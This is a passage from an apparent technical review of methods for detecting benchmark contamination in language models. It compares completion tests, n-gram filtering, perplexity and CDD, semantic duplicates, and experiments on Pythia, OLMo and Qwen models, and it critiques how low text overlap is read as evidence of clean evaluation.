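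In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) trained a classifier to tell the two groups of passages apart without using a language model's responses. Its AUC was 0.999 on WikiMIA-24 and 0.577 on the Hard set. The coverage scores on WikiMIA-24 may therefore reflect the same differences in the texts, though this result does not prove that they do. On the Hard set, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did no better than the classifier.

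Hallinan and colleagues also tested open models whose training data is known. Coverage had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models on the Pile and 0.52 to 0.54 for OLMo models on their own pretraining data. It had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85 for Tülu models on their fine-tuning data, but the unseen examples in that test came from other datasets, so differences between the datasets could again have raised the AUC.

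Repeated sampling reduces misses caused by relying on one greedy path, and it works on hosted models that do not allow temperature 0. But it also gives a clean model more chances to guess the ending. If a clean model has a 10% chance of writing a short stock ending in one sample, it has a 99.5% chance of writing it at least once in 50 samples. The threshold therefore has to come from unseen passages of the same kind, tested with the same number of samples.

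### Matched controls and predictable endings

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer comparison from OLMo 2's public training data. They matched seen and unseen texts by source and vocabulary, and by quality and date where possible. A classifier given only the words could not tell the groups apart (AUC 0.50). The best of 18 detection methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics, such as GSM8K, was easier to detect than other data. When the researchers deliberately made the groups differ, some methods' AUC changed by up to 0.42.

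Matched texts can also set the threshold for a completion test. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-alarm rate of 1.84% estimated from the newer ones. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The likelihood ratio therefore rises from about 4 to about 18 with the longer match. Anand found the same effect of length, but here the prompts were all equally long.

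For scores that vary by degree, such as the probability of a continuation, Cooper and colleagues rank the suspect text among N controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With the 60 AIME problems as controls, the lowest possible p-value was 1/61, or about 1.6%. Testing all 500 MATH-500 questions at that level would produce about 8 false flags in a model that had not been trained on them, even if the controls were perfectly matched. Matched controls account for predictability in general, since anything that makes unseen text easier to complete also raises the threshold, but they do not show whether a particular ending is unusually easy to guess.

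*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) accounts for how predictable each text is. It divides the probability of an ending after its own opening by its average probability after many other openings drawn from the training data. The ratio is low if the ending is also likely after the other openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that a conventional test would classify as memorised failed this stricter test.

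This baseline filters out common endings, but not those that are predictable from a particular question. "Perfect n-th power?" is likely after the MATH-500 prompt and very unlikely after almost any other text, so its ratio would be high even in a model that was never trained on the question. Anand's comparison with other model families accounts for such endings if the other models were not trained on the question and predict text about equally well.

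## Verbatim completion of text that was not in the training data

Using completions to test for contamination depends on what it means for a text to be "in" a dataset, because a completed question is evidence of contamination only if the question was in the training data, and control texts are useful only if they were absent from it. Liu and colleagues removed texts from a training set, trained a new model without them, and found that it could still complete many of them word for word.

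### What counts as being in the data

Researchers usually decide whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues count a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in the dataset. If n equals the length of the text, only exact copies count, while a smaller n includes partial copies too.

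Whether a text counts as a member of the training data can depend on the choice of n. If the data contains "The train leaves the old station at noon", then "The train leaves the station at noon" is a member when n is 4 words but not when n is 5, because the longest run of words the two sentences share is "The train leaves the".

Developers make the same choice when they report contamination. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI checked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta checked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. A benchmark question would pass both checks if the copies in the training data differed from it every few words.

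### Removing texts and retraining

The experiment used models with the GPT-2 architecture and 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers followed four steps:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where its next 25 greedy tokens matched the document exactly. This produced 76,648 texts of 50 tokens for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest.
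3. They deleted every 50-token stretch of training data that shared an n-gram with any of these texts. They tried n = 50, which removes only exact copies, and n = 20, 10 and 5.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the completion test.

The table shows the share of removed texts that the new model still completed exactly.

| Parameters | n = 50 (exact copies) | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
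|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Filtering out exact copies removed about 0.05% of the training data, and the filter with n = 10 removed 1.6%. The filter with n = 5 removed 31%, which few developers would accept, but about 1% of the texts survived it.

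The researchers measured the 40% only on texts that the original model had already completed. These texts are more likely than most to have near-copies or predictable wording, so the 40% is not a false-alarm rate for unseen text in general. When Cooper and colleagues drew newer Wikipedia passages at random, their model completed almost none of them at 50 tokens.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy condition with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed from the training data 1,000 texts that an earlier model had completed, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the texts the earlier model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. The larger training set may also have contained more near-copies, which would help explain why the share is higher than 40%.

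Chance in training affects which texts a model completes. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the data without exact copies. Each run completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the removed texts, but only 22.6% of the texts were completed by all five. So if one model completes a benchmark question and another does not, this does not prove that only the first was trained on it.

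### Why the models still completed them

Liu and colleagues give two explanations for these completions: the data still contained the text in another form, or the text was predictable enough for the model to complete without having stored it.

For example, the model completed a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution after the researchers had removed the exact copies, but the training data still contained the amendment with some words left out and different capitalisation. Partial copies like these account for most of the 40%. When the researchers also removed stretches that matched the texts for 20 consecutive tokens, the figure fell to 8%.

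Other texts came from web pages that repeat the same wording with a different name or title. One genealogy site has nearly identical pages for thousands of surnames, and a model trained on enough of them can complete the page for a new surname.

The texts that remained after the strictest filter were mostly alphabets, numbered lists and similar patterns, such as the ten times table. One was a list of US presidents with their terms of office, which the model continued with Jefferson and Madison. Continuing that list requires knowing names and dates as well as following a pattern, but the model could have learned them from many other texts.

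Two of the surviving texts concern mathematics. One is a list of puzzles, and its prompt ends "Is it possible to remove ten unit cubes from a 3 by". The model correctly continued with a cube made of 27 unit cubes and a condition on its surface area. This wording is very hard to guess, so the same puzzle probably appeared elsewhere in the data, perhaps next to different puzzles. The other text is the contents list of a page of problems from the 2005 AMC 10A competition, which can be completed just by counting because it runs "Problem 1", "Problem 2" and so on.

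The researchers report that they found no case of "creative generalization", meaning a completion that neither similar texts nor a recognisable pattern could explain. The direct evidence is limited, because searching the whole training set for near-copies took so much computation that they did it for only six texts. They found near-copies of all six. They also gave the texts that remained after filtering to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a different part of the web collection. With stricter filters, these models completed a larger share of the remaining texts, which suggests that those texts were increasingly predictable.

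### Fine-tuning on altered versions

Liu and colleagues then tested whether someone could produce this effect deliberately. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They used Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, whose pre-training data was very unlikely to include these texts. For each text, they fine-tuned the models on many altered versions, none of which shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original.

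Some kinds of alteration mostly failed to get the models to reproduce the original text, but with others, even the smallest model could reproduce it word for word after brief fine-tuning. Larger models generally succeeded more often.

The models reconstructed these texts from altered versions in the training data, which together contained enough information to recover the originals. Only someone who already had the original could have made those versions. The completion test therefore correctly indicated exposure, which a search of the training data for shared n-grams would have missed.

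The researchers warn that a dishonest developer could use this to train on a benchmark without an n-gram search detecting it. They did not test this on a benchmark, and they failed to produce the effect with naturally occurring text.

### Learning a text and training on a document

An exact match can show that a model has learned a text without showing that a particular document was in its training data. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel by Suzanne Collins, is newer than Llama 3.1's training data. But as Cooper and colleagues note, the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in that data. A tester who prompted the model with the quoted lines could get a match and wrongly conclude that the model was trained on the novel.

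To judge whether a benchmark score reflects ability, one needs only the weaker claim that the model has learned the items. A model can recall an answer it learned from a forum post or a slightly different copy, which inflates its score just as training on the benchmark itself would. A developer could therefore truthfully report removing all exact copies and still publish an inflated score.

Accusing a developer of training on the test set requires evidence that the benchmark's file, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Qwen2.5's completions of MATH-500 questions do not establish this. It would be better evidence if a model reproduced something found only in the benchmark's files, such as a transcription error or the order of the questions. Even this would not prove intent, because the developer could have unknowingly collected a copy that someone else posted online.

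Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues treat near-copies of training data as absent from it. Cooper and colleagues count a text as a non-member only if no training sequence of the same length is within a chosen distance, such as a few token edits. By this standard, many of the texts that Liu and colleagues removed were still in the data, and completing them was ordinary memorisation.

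This is a fair objection to treating the 40% as evidence that completion tests are unreliable. Liu and colleagues themselves report that completion and membership mostly agree. But the new definition requires choosing a distance instead of n. The altered versions in the fine-tuning experiment could differ from the original in so many places that they would not count as copies under a tolerance of a few edits. Neither definition fully covers what a model can learn from its data.

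### How long and how distinctive a match must be

The strongest argument for completion tests is that a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual text by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that such a match supports a claim about the training data even when the data is secret. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) says the field's usual minimum length for such a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

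Cooper and colleagues' experiments support a minimum match length of about 50 tokens. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages newer than the model's training data, and only one produced a 50-token match. That passage turned out to contain older text, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.06%. For three-token continuations, the rate was about 22%.

They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books published after its training data ended. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage had a probability above 10^−21 given the 50 tokens before it, so the model would practically never produce any of these passages by sampling. That limit corresponds to an average probability of at most 0.38 per token.

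However, using longer texts does not solve the problem of near-copies. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100-token texts, with 50 tokens of each in the prompt. The next table compares the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Length of text | Exact copies removed | n = 20 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| 100 tokens | 43.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

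When only exact copies were removed from the training data, the model completed the longer texts about as often as the shorter ones. With the stricter filters, it completed the longer texts about a third as often as the shorter ones. Requiring longer matches therefore reduces the number of lucky completions, but it does not show whether the model learned from an exact copy or a similar one.

A long match is not enough to show memorisation when the text is predictable. One of the 100-token texts that survived the filter with n = 10 was a list of news archives ordered by year. Fifty matching tokens from such a list are much weaker evidence than ten that include an unexpected number. A convincing match should contain several details that the model could not get from the prompt, a template or common knowledge.

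A model can also reproduce text verbatim because the prompt contains it. Cooper and colleagues gave an assistant version of OLMo 2 32B passages of 50 tokens and asked it to repeat them. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones, so these long matches are not evidence of memorisation.

The 2026 study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned models and prompted them with detailed plot summaries of books. Its main measure counts every run of five or more words that an output shares with the book. The study excluded wording that was also in the prompt, but only where at least five words in a row matched. Cooper points out that with 100 outputs for each of 300 excerpts, the models would write about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Many ordinary five-word phrases could then match by chance. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to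 hundreds of words, as genuine.

Few benchmark questions are long enough to meet the 50-token standard, so the evidence about them has to come from completion rates, as it did for Qwen2.5, rather than single matches. Worked solutions are often much longer. If a model reproduced 50 tokens of a solution, covering more than routine algebra, that would be strong evidence that it had learned that solution. Such a match would also be more directly relevant than a matched question to whether the model's score comes from recall.

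## Contaminated models whose outputs show little overlap

A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that a model learned a text, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it did not. Training on a leaked item can improve a model's predictions without making it recite the item. Reasoning models write long solutions of their own before answering, which may not resemble any published solution. A leaked item may also share almost no wording with the benchmark's version.

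### Learning without recitation

CDD, a test for random samples close to a model's greedy output, can only work if training has made the outputs repetitive. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Omer Sela investigated when this happens.

Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on problems from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. For GSM8K, the training data contained 300 ordinary problems and up to 10 copies each of another 100. Sela then tested how well each detection method distinguished those 100 leaked problems from 100 that were not in the data. Sela varied the model, dataset, number of copies, number of trainable weights and length of training, which gave 144 conditions. Most runs made three passes over the data, so 10 copies of a problem meant 30 exposures.

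Two thirds of the runs used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. The shared dimension of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how much they can store. In the 410-million-parameter model, LoRA at rank 8 adds 8 × (1,024 + 3,072) = 32,768 new weights for a 1,024 by 3,072 matrix. Over 24 layers, this adds about 786,000 weights, or 0.19% of the model's parameters, compared with 5.9% at rank 256.

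Sela compared CDD with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(t))

Here T is the number of tokens and p(t) is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position t. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that predicts the text perfectly has a perplexity of 1. The test flags an item if its perplexity is below a threshold. It doesn't need generated text, but it does need token probabilities, which the leading hosted models seldom provide.

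The table shows detection accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model after three passes. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Trainable weights | Copies | GSM8K: CDD | GSM8K: perplexity | HumanEval: CDD | HumanEval: perplexity | MATH: CDD | MATH: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
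| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| All | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| All | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

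Sela counts an accuracy above 0.55 as better than chance. By this standard, CDD beat chance in 7 of the 27 conditions, none of them with a single copy, and perplexity beat chance in 26.

The count slightly favours perplexity, because Sela chose the thresholds on the same items used to measure accuracy. With 100 leaked and 100 clean items, a meaningless score would reach an accuracy of about 0.54 on average this way, and with the 32 of each in HumanEval, about 0.58. Perplexity's results between 0.56 and 0.59 are therefore weak evidence, but its lead at higher doses is not in doubt. Sela repeated the GSM8K test with ten copies at rank 8 on nine different splits of the data, and perplexity averaged 0.76 against 0.50 for CDD.

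In one leaked GSM8K problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. After full fine-tuning on ten copies of the problem, the model's greedy output and a random sample both reproduced the published solution, which gives the answer 29. After fine-tuning at rank 8 on ten copies, the greedy output gave 42 and a sample gave 38. The model had learned the format of GSM8K solutions, but it did not reproduce this solution or solve the problem.

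### Why recitation appears suddenly

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it falls even when the model predicts the text only a little better. If training raises the typical probability of the correct token from 0.30 to 0.40, perplexity drops from 3.3 to 2.5, which is easy to detect when unseen items stay at 3.3. But the chance of sampling a particular 100-token solution is practically zero in both cases.

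CDD depends on the product of the token probabilities, which stays near zero for most of the range of per-token probability and then rises steeply. The table assumes that all 100 tokens of a greedy output have the same probability, and it counts only exact copies of that output.

| Probability per token | One sample copies the output | At least one of 50 samples does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
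| 0.95 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 0.98 | 13% | 99.9% |

CDD also accepts samples with up to five edits, so the rise begins at somewhat lower probabilities, but it is just as steep. Sela describes the change as abrupt, with no range in which CDD partly works. That is roughly true for a single item, but across a dataset some conditions fall in between, such as 0.72 for HumanEval with all weights trained, presumably because the model memorises some items before others.

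Sela argues that Dong and colleagues got better results with CDD because their models had about 7 billion parameters, so even a low-rank LoRA had millions of trainable weights. On this view, the absolute number of trainable weights determines whether a model memorises. Sela's own results do not quite fit this explanation. With ten copies of GSM8K and three passes, CDD was at chance for the 160-million-parameter model even when all 162 million weights were trainable, but reached 0.92 for the larger model with only 25 million trainable weights. The size of the underlying model must therefore matter as well.

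Perplexity also has limits. Sela computed it on the question, so a low value shows familiarity with the question but not necessarily with the solution. The leaks also came at the very end of training, whereas a text in pretraining data may have appeared only once among trillions of tokens. Fu and colleagues found that similar measures did little better than guessing on pretraining data.

Sela reports detection accuracy but not the share of problems solved, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the undetected leaks raised benchmark scores. A missed leak does less harm if the model still gets the leaked problem wrong. But a leak can also raise a score without making it suspiciously high. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of open English and French models, including some versions deliberately trained on benchmark test sets late in training. It reports that these versions could match the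 scores of leading models without reaching perfect accuracy.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are also difficult to test for overlap, because a tester usually has no text to compare their solutions with. Many reasoning benchmarks contain only questions and short answers. A developer who trains on such a benchmark has to obtain worked solutions elsewhere, often from another model, and seldom publishes them.

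Han Wang and colleagues reproduced this situation in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They leaked a random half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and kept the other half as a clean baseline. They studied leaks both while an ordinary assistant model was learning to reason and at the end of training for models that could already reason.

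The leaks raised scores at both stages. Training on clean reasoning data raised the average score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from about 27% to 38.4%, and adding the leaked questions raised it to 47.2%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 33.3% with clean data and 40.7% with the leak. Four existing reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gained 2.7 to 11.8 points from a leak at the end of training.

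The researchers then tried ten detection methods. Two, the partial-prompt test and CDD, use generated text, and the other eight use token probabilities. The table shows five of the ten, with the AUC averaged over the six benchmarks. "Loss" measures the probability of all tokens, while "min-k%" measures only that of the least likely 20%. LiRA divides the model's average log probability by that of a similar reference model.

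| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, after later training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, after later training | Existing reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-prompt test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50–0.57 |
| CDD | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Min-k% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.55–0.62 |
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.52–0.66 |

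Wang and colleagues conclude that the leak is detectable at first and that later training can hide it, but this is true only of the methods based on probabilities. The two text-based tests were already close to chance before any later training, so there was almost nothing for it to hide. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, and an average AUC from pure guessing would vary by about 0.03, so the values for the partial-prompt test are hard to distinguish from 0.5.

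Later training weakened the evidence of memorisation but did not remove the gain in scores. The contaminated Qwen model still averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model after the same later training, a difference of 5.0 points. The researchers reported a remaining inflation of 7.1 points, but they used a clean model without the later training as the baseline.

### Why long solutions leave so little overlap

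The partial-prompt test probably failed in part because Wang and colleagues trained the models to produce the solution given the question. The training objective did not include predicting the question, so the models would not be expected to get much better at completing it. The loss results support this explanation, with an AUC of 0.75 for loss on the model's responses and only 0.52 for loss on the questions. Sela's models, by contrast, learned from the question and answer together, and perplexity on the question often revealed the leak.

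The test was also less reliable here because the prompts contained 80% of each question, and Anand found frequent false alarms at that length. The prompts were this long because the models tended to answer shorter fragments instead of continuing them. Some of the supposedly clean questions were also not new to every model. One of the existing reasoning models was R1-Distill 7B, and its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could already complete many AIME 2024 questions.

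CDD is less reliable for long solutions. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a sample reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time, but almost never reproduces a 5,000-token one. A model can therefore give each token a very high probability and still produce a different text every time.

The probability-based methods measured how confident the models were in their own answers, not how well they remembered their training text. An outsider would not have QwQ's solutions, so the researchers had each model answer each question eight times and measured the probabilities of those answers. High probabilities show confidence, which can also come from practice on similar problems. After the leaked questions were used to train existing reasoning models, the log probabilities rose by a similar amount for leaked and clean questions. The researchers suggest that these models had learned the underlying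 reasoning instead of particular solutions. If so, their accuracy should also have risen on the clean questions, and comparing accuracy on the two halves would test the idea more directly than log probabilities do.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. When the researchers hid one of the wrong answer options and asked the model to supply it, the model's answer partially matched the hidden option in 76.6% of cases, the highest rate of six models. Its exact recall in a related task was zero. The researchers interpret this contrast as "distributed memorization" and compare the partial-match rate with a random baseline of 5%. But a wrong option is often a typical mistake or a neighbouring term, which a model that reasons well can work out without having seen the question. The partial-match rate on new questions of the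 same kind would be a much better baseline.

### Equivalent items in different words

Most studies of contamination, including those by Golchin and Surdeanu and by Dong and colleagues, start from a leaked copy or a close paraphrase. Hou and colleagues, for example, had a language model reword GSM8K questions but keep all the numbers and the answer. A model trained on a reworded question can still recall the answer, though not the original wording.

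Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The published solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while a duplicate in the training data of Olmo 3 solves the same task with a function that calls itself. The two programs share few runs of words. A model that learned from the duplicate would probably write something like it, and an overlap test against the published solution would find little overlap.

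To estimate how common such duplicates are, the researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning, selected the training items closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set of competitive programming tasks. The filters that developers normally use caught few of them. Together, the five methods tried on CodeForces removed 10.9% of the pairs, and the seven tried on MBPP removed 0.6%.

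The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because they sampled the pretraining data and the judge missed some true duplicates. But false positives could make the figures too high. For each problem, the search considered 100 candidates from each of five datasets. If the judge wrongly accepted 0.3% of them, about three quarters of the problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. In a manual check, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, although a second model then reviewed the accepted pairs. The MBPP figure is more certain than the CodeForces figure, because the judge accepted about 40% of a sample of close matches, far more than errors could explain.

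### Recall, generalisation or something between

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and measured its accuracy on both halves. MuSR contains murder mysteries generated from logical outlines, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles. The equivalent items were new stories based on slightly altered outlines for MuSR, reworded tasks with different programs for MBPP, and paraphrases for ZebraLogic. The last column shows accuracy on a related benchmark before and after training: TrueDetective for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic.

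| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Leaked half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR | Equivalent items | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP | Equivalent items | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
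| ZebraLogic | Equivalent items | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

The gain on MuSR seems to come from learning how to solve stories of this type rather than from recalling particular ones. Accuracy rose as much on the held-out mysteries as on the leaked ones, even though the fine-tuning data contained no version of the held-out mysteries and the researchers found none in the parts of Olmo's data that they searched.

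Exact copies of MBPP, by contrast, raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the leaked half and 2.4 on the held-out half, so most of the gain was specific to the leaked items, as one would expect from recall. The equivalent programs raised accuracy by a similar amount on both halves and by 11.7 points on HumanEval. That looks more like an improvement in programming than contamination, although the 7.2-point gain on the held-out half is only about twice the standard error of either score.

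The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least half the benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The researchers call the MuSR pattern "shallow generalization", meaning the gain carries over to held-out items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence supports the first claim well, but not the second. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

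There is also some doubt about whether duplication caused the gain. Fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo's data barely changed the MuSR score, and the researchers conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to raise it. But Olmo's data seems to contain no mysteries like those in MuSR, so even the closest texts were quite different. Fine-tuning on mysteries generated from entirely new outlines would have been a more informative control. If that had raised the score just as much, the gain would have come from practising the task rather than from overlap with the test.

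### Duplicates at a realistic dose

A further experiment mixed a smaller amount of contaminated data into ordinary fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 40% of the 0.1% of training examples closest to a given MBPP problem were true duplicates, and so estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem. They then put four equivalent versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a training set of 10,000 examples. The table shows how many points higher each model scored after ten passes than a model trained on clean data.

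| Model | Leaked half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Between two thirds and three quarters of the gain also appeared on mysteries that had not leaked in any form. The remaining 3 to 6 points are a rough upper estimate of what the models gained from seeing a version of the mystery they were tested on. Even those points may not come from recalling text, since a model could have learned the logic of an outline from one story and applied it to another.

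The dose is less realistic than it seems, because the researchers took it from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common in programming data, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. Ten passes also expose the model to versions of each leaked mystery 40 times. The contaminated and clean Olmo 3 models did not differ on the held-out half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

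A benchmark score can overstate a model's general ability even when the model reproduces no memorised answers. If training on MuSR-like stories raises the MuSR score by 10 points and helps with nothing else, someone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning will be misled. An overlap test cannot detect this inflation because the model has no stored answer to reproduce.

### Low overlap as evidence of a clean test

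Researchers sometimes report low overlap as evidence that contamination did not affect their results. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three consecutive sentences from stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles and asked 20 open models to fill the gaps. Only 1,624 of the 1,279,880 responses (0.13%) had a ROUGE score above 0.8 against the missing text, and the highest rate for any model was 0.30%. The researchers conclude that direct reproduction of training data is not a main driver of their results.

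This is good evidence for that narrow claim. If a response shares little wording with the original, its quality cannot come from recitation, though the model may still have remembered a name or an event from the article.

Low overlap is negligible evidence that the passages were absent from the training data. Wikipedia is a standard part of such data, so the models had almost certainly seen many of the articles. Cooper and colleagues tested 50-token Wikipedia completions and measured reproduction rates of 0.74% for seen passages and 0.04% for newer ones. At those rates, a failure to reproduce a passage has a likelihood ratio of 99.26/99.96, or 0.993, for exposure, and would lower a 50% prior probability of exposure to 49.8%.

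Hossain and colleagues generated the responses in a way that made recitation harder to detect. They sampled at temperature 0.8, which can miss weakly memorised text that greedy decoding would reproduce, and their prompts mostly asked for a plausible continuation rather than the original text. Responses could also be up to twice as long as the missing text. A model that recited the missing text and then wrote as much again would have a ROUGE recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67, which is below the threshold.

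A rate per response is also a poor measure of how many passages were memorised. The researchers collected 140 responses for each of the 9,142 gaps, using different models and prompts. The 1,624 near-copies could come from as few as 12 gaps or as many as 1,624, which would be 18% of the benchmark. Counting the gaps that at least one model filled almost word for word would give the actual number.

Hossain and colleagues also point out that some small models did better than much larger ones, which they consider more consistent with real differences in ability than with memorisation. But the small models led in quality as judged by another language model. The larger models generally did better on the automatic scores, which recitation would affect more directly. The larger models may just be better at predicting text, so these results are not evidence for or against memorisation. The researchers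 acknowledge that more rigorous tests would give stronger guarantees.

Overlap can also be low because a model does not attempt the task. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, gave three frontier models the first 35% of each question and asked for the rest. The models usually did not attempt a faithful continuation. Gemini 3 Flash attempted one more often than the other two and came somewhat closer to the original text, so part of the difference between the models comes from how they responded to the request rather than what they had memorised.

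A comparison with text that no model can have seen makes such results easier to interpret. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, had to pick the original description of a place from four versions. Both picked it more often than chance, which alone would have looked like memorisation. The researchers then made up 200 new descriptions by combining details of different places, altered them in the same way, and found practically the same preference for the unaltered versions. The models were evidently responding to something in the style of the unaltered text.

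This control protects only against false alarms, so the quiz could still miss memorisation. GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries, so its answers may have depended little on the texts. The researchers corrected for this by placing the original in every position and averaging the probabilities, but averaging cannot recover a preference that the model never expressed. To find out whether the quiz can detect memorisation, they would also need texts that the model has certainly memorised, such as famous speeches. If the model failed to recognise those too, its failure on the benchmark would be weak evidence that it had not memorised the benchmark. For an open model, a researcher can create such a check by fine-tuning a copy on some of the test items and running the same test on it.
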